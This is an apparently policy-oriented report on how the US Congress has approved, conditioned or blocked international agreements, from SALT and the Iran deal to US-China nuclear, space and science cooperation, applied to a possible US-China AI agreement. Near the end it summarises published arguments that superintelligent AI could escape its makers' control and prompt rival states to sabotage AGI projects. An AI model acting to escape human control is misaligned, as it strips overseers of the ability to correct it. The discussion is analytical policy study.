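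The most effective critic was Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat who distrusted the thaw with Moscow and objected to the higher number of Soviet launchers. Officials answered that the United States led in multiple warheads, bombers and overseas bases. Jackson replied that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". According to an article in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration showed signs of accepting that argument only after the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the agreements to the floor without reservations. Jackson dropped a proposal that threatened to abrogate the agreement over future Soviet weapons programs.

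In its final form, Jackson's amendment only urged the president to ensure that the next treaty did not set a lower ceiling for American long-range nuclear forces than for Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it by 56 to 35 on the day it passed the resolution. The House had already voted on its own version, so it had to vote again, and accepted the Senate's by 308 to 4. Congress used the same law to endorse parts of a US-Soviet declaration on avoiding military confrontation (U.S. Congress 1972). Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, called the process "a cooperative venture". Both agreements took effect on October 3, a little over four months after the signing.

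The amendment did not change the text agreed in Moscow, so the Soviet government had nothing to renegotiate, and its effect came later. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that Jackson wanted a demand few senators could oppose, which would strengthen American negotiators and give him grounds to attack any agreement they reached. It helped that his definition of equality kept changing. On August 3 he asked for equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. Eight days later he wanted to include throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, and by September 7 he was counting bombers as well. Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty set the same overall ceiling for both countries, and Jackson still found it badly deficient. If Congress approved a first AI agreement and demanded equality in the second, senators could argue in the same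 way over whether to count chips, data centers or the abilities of models.

The Interim Agreement outlasted Nixon's presidency. It expired in October 1977, under Carter, but the two governments kept to its limits. They did much the same with SALT II, although the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in 1982 he declared that the United States would not undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint (Congressional Research Service, *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, 2001). He abandoned the limits in 1986. For about nine years, the main limits on American long-range missiles rested on political commitments, which survived a change of party in the White House.

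### Can an ordinary law replace a treaty?

A president who wanted Congress to approve an AI agreement by ordinary law would cite the 1972 missile agreement, because there are few other precedents. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on it in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements That Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996). The office also cited two later arrangements, for American monitors and then peacekeepers in the Sinai, but neither limited American weapons. In a footnote, it quoted a State Department lawyer who had observed in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. The 1972 precedent shows that Congress can approve an arms limit by statute, but senators might not accept the practice for a permanent agreement or for one they disliked.

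Yale law professor Oona Hathaway (2008) argues in *Treaties' End* that almost all international agreements should go to both houses of Congress as congressional-executive agreements. The House would gain a vote, and a small group of senators would find it harder to block an agreement that most of Congress supports, as opponents of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had done since 1994. She also expects these commitments to be more reliable, because the law approving an agreement can also implement it and restrict a president's power to withdraw.

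Hathaway also looked for a principle that determines which subjects go to the Senate as treaties and which go through both houses, and found none. Most fisheries and maritime agreements go through both houses, while the Law of the Sea Convention went to the Senate as a treaty. Investment agreements have used both forms. She traces the pattern to historical accidents, including the concerns of slaveholding states at the founding and a 1950s campaign against human rights treaties, which some opponents feared would be used to challenge segregation. She found that almost no other country makes international law the way the Treaty Clause prescribes. Her proposal is limited to laws passed after negotiators have finished the text, so Congress would have to vote on the AI agreement itself and could not authorize a president in advance to make one.

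Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, entirely rejects the use of statutes in place of treaties. As Hathaway summarizes his view, the Constitution provides one procedure for making treaties, and the absence of the word "only" does not permit a second. Tribe argues that if Congress could do by statute whatever a treaty does, it could enter into agreements on its own, even though Article II gives the president the controlling role in negotiation. His reading is faithful to the text, but it implies that the Senate should have considered NAFTA, the World Trade Organization and the Bretton Woods agreements of 1945 as treaties. Few officials would now accept that the United States joined the International Monetary Fund unconstitutionally.

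Peter Spiro's objection is harder to answer for arms control. He argues that practice between the branches creates norms, much as court decisions create precedent, and that these norms have given treaties and congressional-executive agreements separate domains. By that reasoning, the 1972 missile agreement, a five-year stopgap, is weak precedent against decades of arms treaties. Louis Henkin, who considered the two forms broadly interchangeable, also cautioned that doubts might arise over a major alliance or disarmament agreement, which seems to need the "dignity" of a treaty. Hathaway replies that a law approved by both houses is more legitimate than a treaty and suitable for even the most important commitments.

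Southern delegates in the 1780s feared that a northern majority would trade away navigation of the Mississippi in a deal with Spain, and the two-thirds rule gave them a veto. Bowker, in *Too Quick to Dismiss the Founders' Concerns*, praised Hathaway's article but thought she gave such worries too little weight. The rule may also produce agreements that the other party will keep, because it forces a president to win over some of that party's members. Hathaway's argument about withdrawal has weakened since 2008. In a 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, Justice Department lawyers denied that Congress could even delay a withdrawal, and a president could make the same claim about an agreement approved by statute.

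### The Iran deal and the Cotton letter

On July 14, 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted more intrusive inspections and limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States mostly had to waive sanctions, which existing statutes already allowed the president to do. The State Department later told Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty, he said one reason was that it had become impossible to get treaties through the Senate.

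Presidents had restrained weapons informally before the Iran deal. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases, and Mikhail Gorbachev followed with cuts of his own. Bush had neither consulted nor informed the Senate, the Congressional Research Service notes, yet many members of Congress praised him. Obama met opposition instead, and it began before the Iran deal was reached.

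On March 9, 2015, during the talks, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who had been in the Senate for two months, organized it. The senators wrote that any deal Congress had not approved was "a mere executive agreement", which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain for years, perhaps decades.

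The senators who signed the letter were right that the next president could revoke the deal. It was even weaker than they said, because the administration regarded it as less than an executive agreement. *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* (Rome, 2015) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter a "propaganda ploy" and replied that revoking the deal would be a "blatant violation of international law". If the deal was only a political commitment, however, leaving it would break a promise but would not violate any law.

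The letter shows that opponents of an agreement do not have to wait for a vote. They can tell the other side during the talks that the promise will expire when the president leaves office, and the other side may then offer less. Opponents of an AI agreement could tell Chinese negotiators the same thing.

USIP's *GOP Letter and Responses* lists seven Republicans who did not sign the letter: Lamar Alexander, Susan Collins, Bob Corker, Dan Coats, Jeff Flake, Lisa Murkowski and Thad Cochran. Six of the thirteen Republicans who had voted for New START were still in the Senate, and only one of them, Johnny Isakson, signed. A small group of Republicans was still open to arms agreements with adversaries, but it had shrunk by more than half in a little over four years.

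### A review that could only block

Corker, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had proposed a bill to give Congress a formal say. Obama threatened to veto it, then accepted a softer version. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin offered an amendment to treat any deal as a treaty, but the Senate rejected it 57 to 39. The Senate then passed the bill, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, 98 to 1, with only Cotton opposed. The House passed it 400 to 25, and Obama signed it in May 2015.

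The act required the president to send Congress the full text of any deal and barred him from lifting sanctions imposed by statute while Congress reviewed it. The review period was normally 30 days, but 60 if the text arrived in midsummer, which it did. Congress could pass a resolution approving or disapproving the deal, or do nothing. Only disapproval would stop the president from waiving the sanctions. Members could not amend the deal or attach conditions to it.

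Under the act, Obama could veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Thirty-four senators, enough to defeat a treaty, were therefore enough to save the deal. Critics saw this as a surrender of the Senate's power, but the alternative was no review at all, and most senators evidently preferred a weak check.

Obama did not need his veto. On September 10, Senate supporters of a resolution of disapproval tried to end debate and force a vote on it, but fell two votes short of the required 60, 58 to 42. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to proceed. Two further attempts failed, and the review period ran out on September 17. House Republicans brought up a resolution of approval so that members would have to take a position. It failed, with 162 in favor and 269 against, and no Republican supported it.

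The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief served American security. Donald Trump certified twice in 2017 and then refused in October. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions by simple majorities, with no filibuster. Republicans controlled both houses, but Congress did not restore the sanctions. On May 8, 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose them, a decision that required no vote either. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

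### The form or the division?

| | Interim Agreement (1972) | Iran deal (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from agreement to the end of action in Congress | About four months | About two months |
| Votes needed | Majorities in both houses, and two thirds of senators voting to end a filibuster | None to approve; two thirds of both houses to block it over a veto |
| Congress's power to amend | Could add conditions to the approving law; added a request about the next agreement | None |
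| Under later presidents | Ford and Carter kept it until it expired | Trump left within 16 months of taking office |

Obama gained only about two months by avoiding a vote of approval. The important difference between the two agreements was their support in the Senate. The Interim Agreement had 88 senators behind it and could have passed in any form. The Iran deal had 42, too few for a treaty, a filibuster-proof law or even a simple majority. Choosing a congressional-executive agreement over a treaty changes the outcome only when between 60 and 66 senators and a majority of the House support the agreement. Neither agreement fell in that range, nor did the test ban or New START.

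Defenders of political commitments can therefore blame partisan division, rather than the agreement's form, for what happened to the Iran deal. They have good evidence. Reagan kept to the SALT II limits for years without any legal duty to do so. A president determined to leave an agreement can also abandon a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Trump accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5, and withdrew from it in 2019.

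The Iran deal's form made it easier for Trump to leave, though it was not why he left. Because Obama needed no Republican votes, he never had to bargain for them as he had over New START, and no Republican in either house had voted for the deal and would have to defend that vote. Trump disliked New START too, but he never withdrew from it. Obama had also only waived the sanctions laws, which remained in force. Officials had to renew the waivers every few months, so Trump could restore much of the pressure on Iran by letting them lapse. If Congress had repealed the sanctions, he would have had to find other legal authority or ask for a new law. But only 42 senators supported the deal, so Congress was never going to repeal them.

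## Earlier cooperation with China: nuclear power, space and science

No president has asked the Senate to approve an arms treaty with China alone, so the closest evidence of how Congress treats agreements with Beijing comes from technical cooperation. Congress let a binding agreement on nuclear power take effect in 1985 but kept American companies from using it for twelve years. In 2011, Congress used a spending bill to cut off nearly all joint work between NASA and China. Members of Congress also attacked a 1979 science agreement, which the executive branch renewed in 2024 only after narrowing it so that it no longer covered AI.

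### How a nuclear agreement takes effect

American companies may export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to another country only after the two governments make a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, class these as congressional-executive agreements, even though Congress usually does not vote on them. Congress authorized them in advance by statute and kept a right to review them.

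The president first sends the text of the agreement to the foreign affairs committees of both houses, with an official assessment of whether the safeguards would keep American exports out of weapons programs, and consults the committees for at least 30 days. The president then submits the agreement to the full Congress for another 60 days, with a written finding that it poses no "unreasonable risk" to American security. Weekends count toward the total, but the count pauses when either chamber adjourns for more than three days and restarts from zero if a Congress ends. After the 60 days, the agreement may enter into force unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it.

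The president can veto that resolution, so 34 senators are enough to save an agreement, as they were with the Iran deal. The procedure also gives opponents some help, because the resolution goes to the floor automatically if a committee has not acted on it within 45 days. A chairman therefore cannot block it by keeping it in committee, as Jesse Helms did with the test ban treaty.

Section 123 lists nine requirements for an agreement, not all of which apply to countries that already have nuclear weapons. If the president exempts an agreement from a requirement that does apply, congressional inaction is no longer enough, and the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it.

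Until 1985 opponents could block an agreement more easily, because majorities in both houses could do so with a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* undermined vetoes of this kind. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in a law of July 12, 1985. Ronald Reagan submitted the first nuclear agreement with China twelve days later.

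### The 1985 agreement and its conditions

Reagan watched officials initial the nuclear cooperation agreement in Beijing in April 1984. His administration then held it back for more than a year while seeking clearer assurances about China's nuclear exports. Senator Alan Cranston had reported that Chinese technicians were at a suspected weapons facility in Pakistan.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) describes two main objections in Congress. The first concerned verification, because China had refused international inspection of what the United States would supply, and the agreement left the two governments to arrange visits and exchanges of information later. The second was that the United States had agreed to consider favorably any Chinese request to reprocess spent fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons.

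The other objection was that China had not put its promises in writing. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who led the opposition in the House, reported that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of China's export policy. Chinese officials had reportedly "nodded their assent" but signed nothing. A State Department official later confirmed to a House committee that the assurances were oral.

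Markey argued that the agreement failed two of the statutory requirements and that Reagan should resubmit it with exemptions. If Reagan had done so, both houses would have had to vote to approve it. The administration maintained that the agreement met every requirement. The acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, agreed but told Reagan in a classified memorandum that he had concerns about China's assurances.

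Congress voted anyway, because a resolution of approval could carry conditions. The Senate passed one by voice vote in November 1985 and the House by 307 to 112 in December, on terms the administration had accepted. The resulting law, *Public Law 99-183* (1985), barred any agency from licensing a nuclear export to China until the president had made three certifications and Congress had then been in session for 30 more days. First, the president had to certify that the arrangements for visits and information were designed to ensure peaceful use. Second, he had to certify that China had supplied more information about its policies and was not violating the American law against helping other countries get nuclear weapons. Third, he had to certify that the promise to consider reprocessing requests favorably did not prejudice the American decision on them.

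The nuclear cooperation agreement took effect on December 30, 1985. Congress had not changed its text, but American reactor builders could not sell anything under it until a president vouched for China. Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush did so. Bill Clinton later told Congress that this was because of continuing doubts about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons program.

After Chinese troops killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, Congress added more conditions on nuclear cooperation. The House passed a package of sanctions by 418 to 0, and the Senate passed its own by 81 to 10. The final law, enacted in February 1990, suspended nuclear cooperation until the president certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping others build nuclear weapons. The president also had to report either that China had made progress on political reform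 or that lifting the suspension was in the national interest. Congress could tie an AI agreement to China's conduct toward Taiwan in the same way that it tied the nuclear agreement to human rights.

Clinton took up the certification in 1997, as he prepared for a state visit by China's leader, Jiang Zemin. American companies lobbied for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion. Markey and 61 other members wrote to Clinton urging him not to certify. The House voted 393 to 29 to lengthen the final review from 30 days to 120, but the change never became law. Shortly before the summit, China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter not to begin new nuclear projects in Iran. Clinton certified in January 1998, and the review ended on March 18 without a law blocking the certification.

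Defenders of conditions can point out that China refused to put its assurances in writing in 1985, but by 1998 had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and given a written promise about Iran. It is hard to tell how much of this China did to obtain American reactors, since it also wanted a successful summit and better relations generally. Chinese negotiators could draw a less encouraging lesson, because their government made a binding agreement with Reagan but could not buy reactors under it until Clinton's second term.

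### The 2015 renewal

Barack Obama submitted a successor agreement on April 21, 2015. It runs for 30 years, though either country can end it with a year's notice. It lets China enrich American-supplied uranium to just under 20 percent, well short of weapons grade, and reprocess American-supplied fuel at sites under international safeguards or eligible for them.

By then the critics' main worry was military use of American technology. Chinese engineers had apparently copied the pumps of the American Westinghouse AP1000 reactor. The White House's assessment acknowledged that China was using foreign technology and closer links between civilian and military work to strengthen its forces. Thomas Countryman, a State Department official, conceded that the Chinese "will make every attempt" to benefit from American nuclear technology, including militarily, according to Physics Today's *Renewal of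 Sino-US nuclear accord in question*. He thought the American government could manage that risk once the agreement was in place. Senator Marco Rubio of Florida disagreed, and PBS reported his complaint that Chinese entities were still transferring sensitive military technology to Iran and North Korea.

On July 15, the day after the Iran deal, Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against the agreement with China. It left committee automatically, but the Senate never voted on it. The review period ended on July 31, and the agreement entered into force in October. The United States thus made a binding 30-year agreement with China without a vote in either house, in the same summer that Congress fought over a nonbinding deal with Iran.

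Commercial interests explain much of the difference. Westinghouse was already building four reactors in China, and the Commerce Department ranked the country as the top export market for American nuclear goods and services. Reactor companies wanted the agreement because it let them sell there. An agreement to limit frontier AI would restrict companies, so it would probably have less business support.

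The agreement also left the executive branch free to stop the trade, because each export still needs a license. In October 2018, under the NRC's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018), regulators began to presume approval only for certain requests, such as those for reactors already under construction, and to presume denial for others. They later suspended exports to China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, citing national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group*. The Oman Observer's *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department suspended licenses for parts used in Chinese nuclear plants in June 2025, during a trade war. None of these restrictions required a president to withdraw from the agreement or ask Congress to act. An agreement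 that only permits cooperation can therefore stay in force for decades while officials allow very little of it.

### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, opposed cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses. He chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the budgets of NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In April 2011 he put a provision into that year's spending law that barred both from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless a later law specifically authorized it. The provision, known as the Wolf Amendment, also stopped NASA from paying to host official Chinese visitors.

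A provision like this is much easier to enact than a separate law. Congress has to fund the government, and a president who objects to one provision would have to veto the whole spending bill to block it. The provision lasts only as long as the funding, but Congress has kept renewing it for NASA.

The White House tested the ban within weeks. In May 2011 its science office, led by Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington. One was on innovation policy, and the other was the two governments' main annual dialogue. Holdren met China's science minister, Wan Gang. The talks cost about $3,500, including a dinner, according to SpaceNews.

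The Justice Department defended him in an opinion dated September 19, *Unconstitutional Restrictions on Activities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Its lawyers reasoned that the Constitution gives the president exclusive power to conduct diplomacy, including the choice of officials who carry it out, and that Congress could not take that power away by refusing to pay for those officials' time. They concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the activities the office had asked about were diplomacy, so the office's staff could continue them.

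Three weeks later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) found that the science office had violated the ban. By spending money that Congress had forbidden it to spend, the office had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than Congress has given them. The GAO applied the provision as written and did not try to rebut the Justice Department's theory of diplomacy. It noted that laws carry a "heavy presumption in favor of constitutionality", as SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China* reported.

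The two opinions therefore addressed different questions, and no court has settled which prevails. The GAO cannot punish anyone, and only the Justice Department, which had told Holdren he could go ahead, could have brought a criminal case under the Antideficiency Act. At a House hearing in November, Wolf told Holdren's office that "following the law is not voluntary", and Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* described the threat to the office's funding. Congress responded by cutting the office's budget for the next year by about a third.

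Under the executive branch's theory, Congress could not use a spending bill to block AI talks such as the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The theory would give less protection to work that might follow, such as testing models alongside Chinese engineers or running a shared monitoring system. That work looks more like an ordinary government program than diplomacy, and Congress decides which programs to fund. One paragraph in a yearly spending law could therefore stop an agency from carrying out an AI agreement that the president had lawfully made.

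NASA's experience with the Wolf Amendment suggests that such a paragraph would work. The ban covers only bilateral projects and allows exceptions through a process involving Congress and the FBI. But it has had the effect of "chilling nearly all potential cooperation", according to The Space Review. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* covers an argument over repealing it, but the pressure in Congress is against repeal. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) reviewed NASA-supported research with Chinese institutions, some of them connected to China's defense industry, and identified hundreds of publications that may have broken the rule. The committee blamed universities as well as NASA. It found that universities did not appear to verify or enforce the conditions of their grants adequately, according to Ropes & Gray's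 *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026).

### The science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement in 1979, the year the two countries opened diplomatic relations. It is an executive agreement that sets general terms for research between the two governments. The Congressional Research Service estimates that agencies have made about 30 protocols and 40 further agreements under it, in fields from agriculture to nuclear fusion. The agreement lasts five years at a time, and presidents of both parties renewed it. The first Trump administration renewed it in 2018, after adding amendments on intellectual property and forced technology transfer.

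The agreement was next due for renewal in August 2023. That June, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on China, and nine Republican colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken urging him to let it expire. They argued that China would use the research to strengthen its military. They cited a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched balloons to study the atmosphere. A few months before the letter, the US Air Force had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina.

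Critics also complained of China's theft of American technology and damaging hacking operations linked to the Chinese state (The Washington Times, 2024). American officials wanted Chinese agencies to share data as openly as American ones did.

Many scientists wanted to keep the agreement. In August 2023, Stanford physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson wrote to President Joe Biden asking him to renew it, and more than a thousand academics signed the letter. They argued that ending cooperation would hurt American research because China now produces so much good science. Supporters often cite a 1990s study of about 250,000 Chinese women, run jointly by American and Chinese health agencies, which showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. Zhang (2024), in *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars*, valued the agreement as a stable framework for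 long-term work.

The two sides were partly arguing about different research. A birth defects study has little military value, so citing it does not address concerns about advanced computing. The balloon project does not show that the agreement helped China spy, because high-altitude balloons are an old and widely available technology.

The Biden administration extended the agreement by six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024 while it negotiated new terms. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. In September the House passed a bill that would have required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of any science agreement with China, with a justification on national security grounds, and then wait before signing or renewing it. Existing law required a report only after signature. The Senate did not pass the bill.

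On December 13, 2024, five weeks before Biden left office, the United States and China exchanged notes renewing their science and technology agreement for five years. Martina and Brunnstrom (2024), in *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China*, reported that Republicans still objected. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. The South China Morning Post reported that the new version also has stronger terms on researcher safety, dispute settlement and data sharing, and that American agencies will review each project more closely.

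Congress was only partly responsible for these changes. The State Department had its own concerns, some of which the 2018 amendments had already addressed. But members who wanted the agreement to end got a much narrower one without passing a law, because officials knew that each renewal would bring another fight. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the agreement is still useful. For AI, however, the agreement is of little use, and officials who wanted joint research on AI safety would have to negotiate a separate arrangement.

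### A bill to cut AI ties

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on January 29, 2025, to make such research illegal. Days earlier, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused American technology stocks to fall sharply. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, published by his office, says he wants to cut China off from "American ingenuity".

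The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, with the same criminal penalties as for breaking export controls, up to 20 years in prison. A separate section would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body, or to exchange research information with China. A company or university that broke this rule would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Violators would also lose their federal grants and contracts, and a foreign scientist with permanent residence in the United States could face deportation. The bill defines AI broadly enough to include any automated process that uses computation to help make a decision.

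*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill would damage American innovation more than China's. The import ban, read literally, would stop an American researcher from downloading a Chinese model to look for its weaknesses. The Senate has shown little interest in the bill. LegiList's tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action after the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

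A ban like Hawley's, if enacted, would obstruct an AI agreement more than the Wolf Amendment does, because the Wolf Amendment restricts only federal money. Hawley's text makes no exception for safety research or for work under an agreement between governments. An engineer at an American company who helped a Chinese state laboratory test a dangerous model could be breaking the law, even if both presidents had asked for the test. A sole executive agreement could not override the statute, so the president would need a new law or a self-executing treaty.

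## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Ten weeks before Hawley introduced his bill, a commission that advises Congress proposed that the federal government fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. It modeled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Congress has not created such a program, but a president who wanted an agreement limiting frontier AI would still have to persuade senators that winning a race with China is the wrong goal, or at least not the only one.

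### A commission that can only advise

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, the same month that Bill Clinton signed a law opening the way to permanent normal trade relations with China. The commission reports each year on how trade with China affects American security. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the House speaker and the House minority leader each choose three of its 12 members, so each party gets half the seats.

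The commission holds hearings and receives classified briefings, but it cannot write rules or introduce a bill, and Congress does not have to respond to its recommendations. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on November 19, made 32 recommendations. The AGI program came first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how many would have backed the AGI program on its own.

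The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and named two steps. The first was to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for officials to commit to a long construction program. The second was to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items needed for AI development. DX is the Pentagon's highest priority rating for orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so the project could get its chips ahead of commercial customers.

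The recommendation did not include a budget, a lead agency or a plan for controlling the resulting system. It also defined AGI in two ways, as a system "as good as or better than" human capabilities across all cognitive domains and as one that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second, so officials could not tell from the text when the United States had reached the goal.

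### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report did not support this claim. It mentioned AGI only in making the recommendation, and the chapter behind it, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), described a broad industrial and military effort instead. China had a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate, its state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had exceeded $150 billion. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from part of 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, mostly for autonomous vehicles and surveillance.

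The same chapter put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited the chairman of Alibaba, a leading Chinese AI developer, who said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind. The commission had also heard testimony that year from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, on the investment and institutions behind China's commercial AI development.

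Critics also found basic errors in the chapter. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the text behind the commission's top recommendation, though they do not show that the commission was wrong about China.

The lack of public evidence does not prove that China had no such program. The commissioners had seen classified material, and Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI as their goal. But American companies have the same goal without a government program of that kind.

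The commission's own staff later gave a different account of Chinese policy in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026). The paper notes that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply human-level intelligence. Chinese officials use the term for goals such as raising factory productivity. According to the paper, China hopes to lead by spreading cheap, open models through its economy and improving them with the data their use generates, rather than by building a single breakthrough model. The paper leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it because American export controls limit its access to chips. If export controls are the reason, China might join a race to AGI as soon as it had the hardware.

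### Sabotage, escalation and control

The best-known strategic case against the project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI far beyond human ability could give one country decisive power over the others or escape its makers' control. A rival that feared either outcome would not wait for the project to succeed. The data centers would be hard to hide and easy to damage, so China could sabotage them with cyberattacks and, if those failed, might bomb them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want the United States to compete, for instance by making more AI chips at home, but not to bid openly for a monopoly on superintelligence.

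Their argument assumes that China could see how close the project was to a breakthrough and would risk war with a nuclear power to stop it. It also applies to a private American company equally close to a breakthrough. A government program would mainly make the bid more visible and its purpose harder to deny. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a similar concern, that a national project could alarm China into joining the race or threatening sabotage. The commission's chapter contains a small precedent. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player. Chinese commentators called this a "Sputnik moment", and the Chinese government published its national AI plan two months later.

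*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race for it makes war more likely and gives the leading country reason to neglect safety. As an alternative, it considers a system of international control that includes China.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several scientists on the original Manhattan Project later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to work with too little caution. They had gone ahead with the first test despite a small estimated risk of igniting the atmosphere. The paper does not reject a government AGI project, but it recommends that any such project spend heavily on assessing China's actual progress.

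### The commissioners' replies

In February 2025, Axios (2025) asked two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, about some of these worries. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said the government would work through contracts with companies, as it had on the atomic bomb and the Apollo program. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That explains why he would want the United States to get AGI first, but it doesn't address the risk that nobody could control the system. Schriver was relaxed about light regulation and said he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

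Kuiken also answered the complaint about evidence, saying that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. DeepSeek's success two weeks earlier seemed to support his view, although some analysts later found that its performance was in line with existing trends. Governments have to prepare for threats they cannot confirm, but if the United States must always assume that China is further ahead than the evidence shows, no finding about China could justify slowing down.

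A better case for a state program is that companies are already trying to build AGI, and a government project could guard the models against theft more closely than a company under commercial pressure. Officials could also stop work that looked too dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that if they reached that conclusion, a national project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Federal ownership might even make an agreement with China easier, because the president would be limiting the government's own program, as with nuclear weapons. The commission did not propose federal ownership, though, and the companies could have kept control of their models under the contracts it proposed.

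### What Congress paid for

Congress has passed no law creating an AGI program. Its tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and begin work on self-improving models for science and engineering. According to an estimate that Luong cites, four American technology companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments that year, more than two thousand times as much. In the annual defense bill passed that December, Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left building frontier models to private companies.

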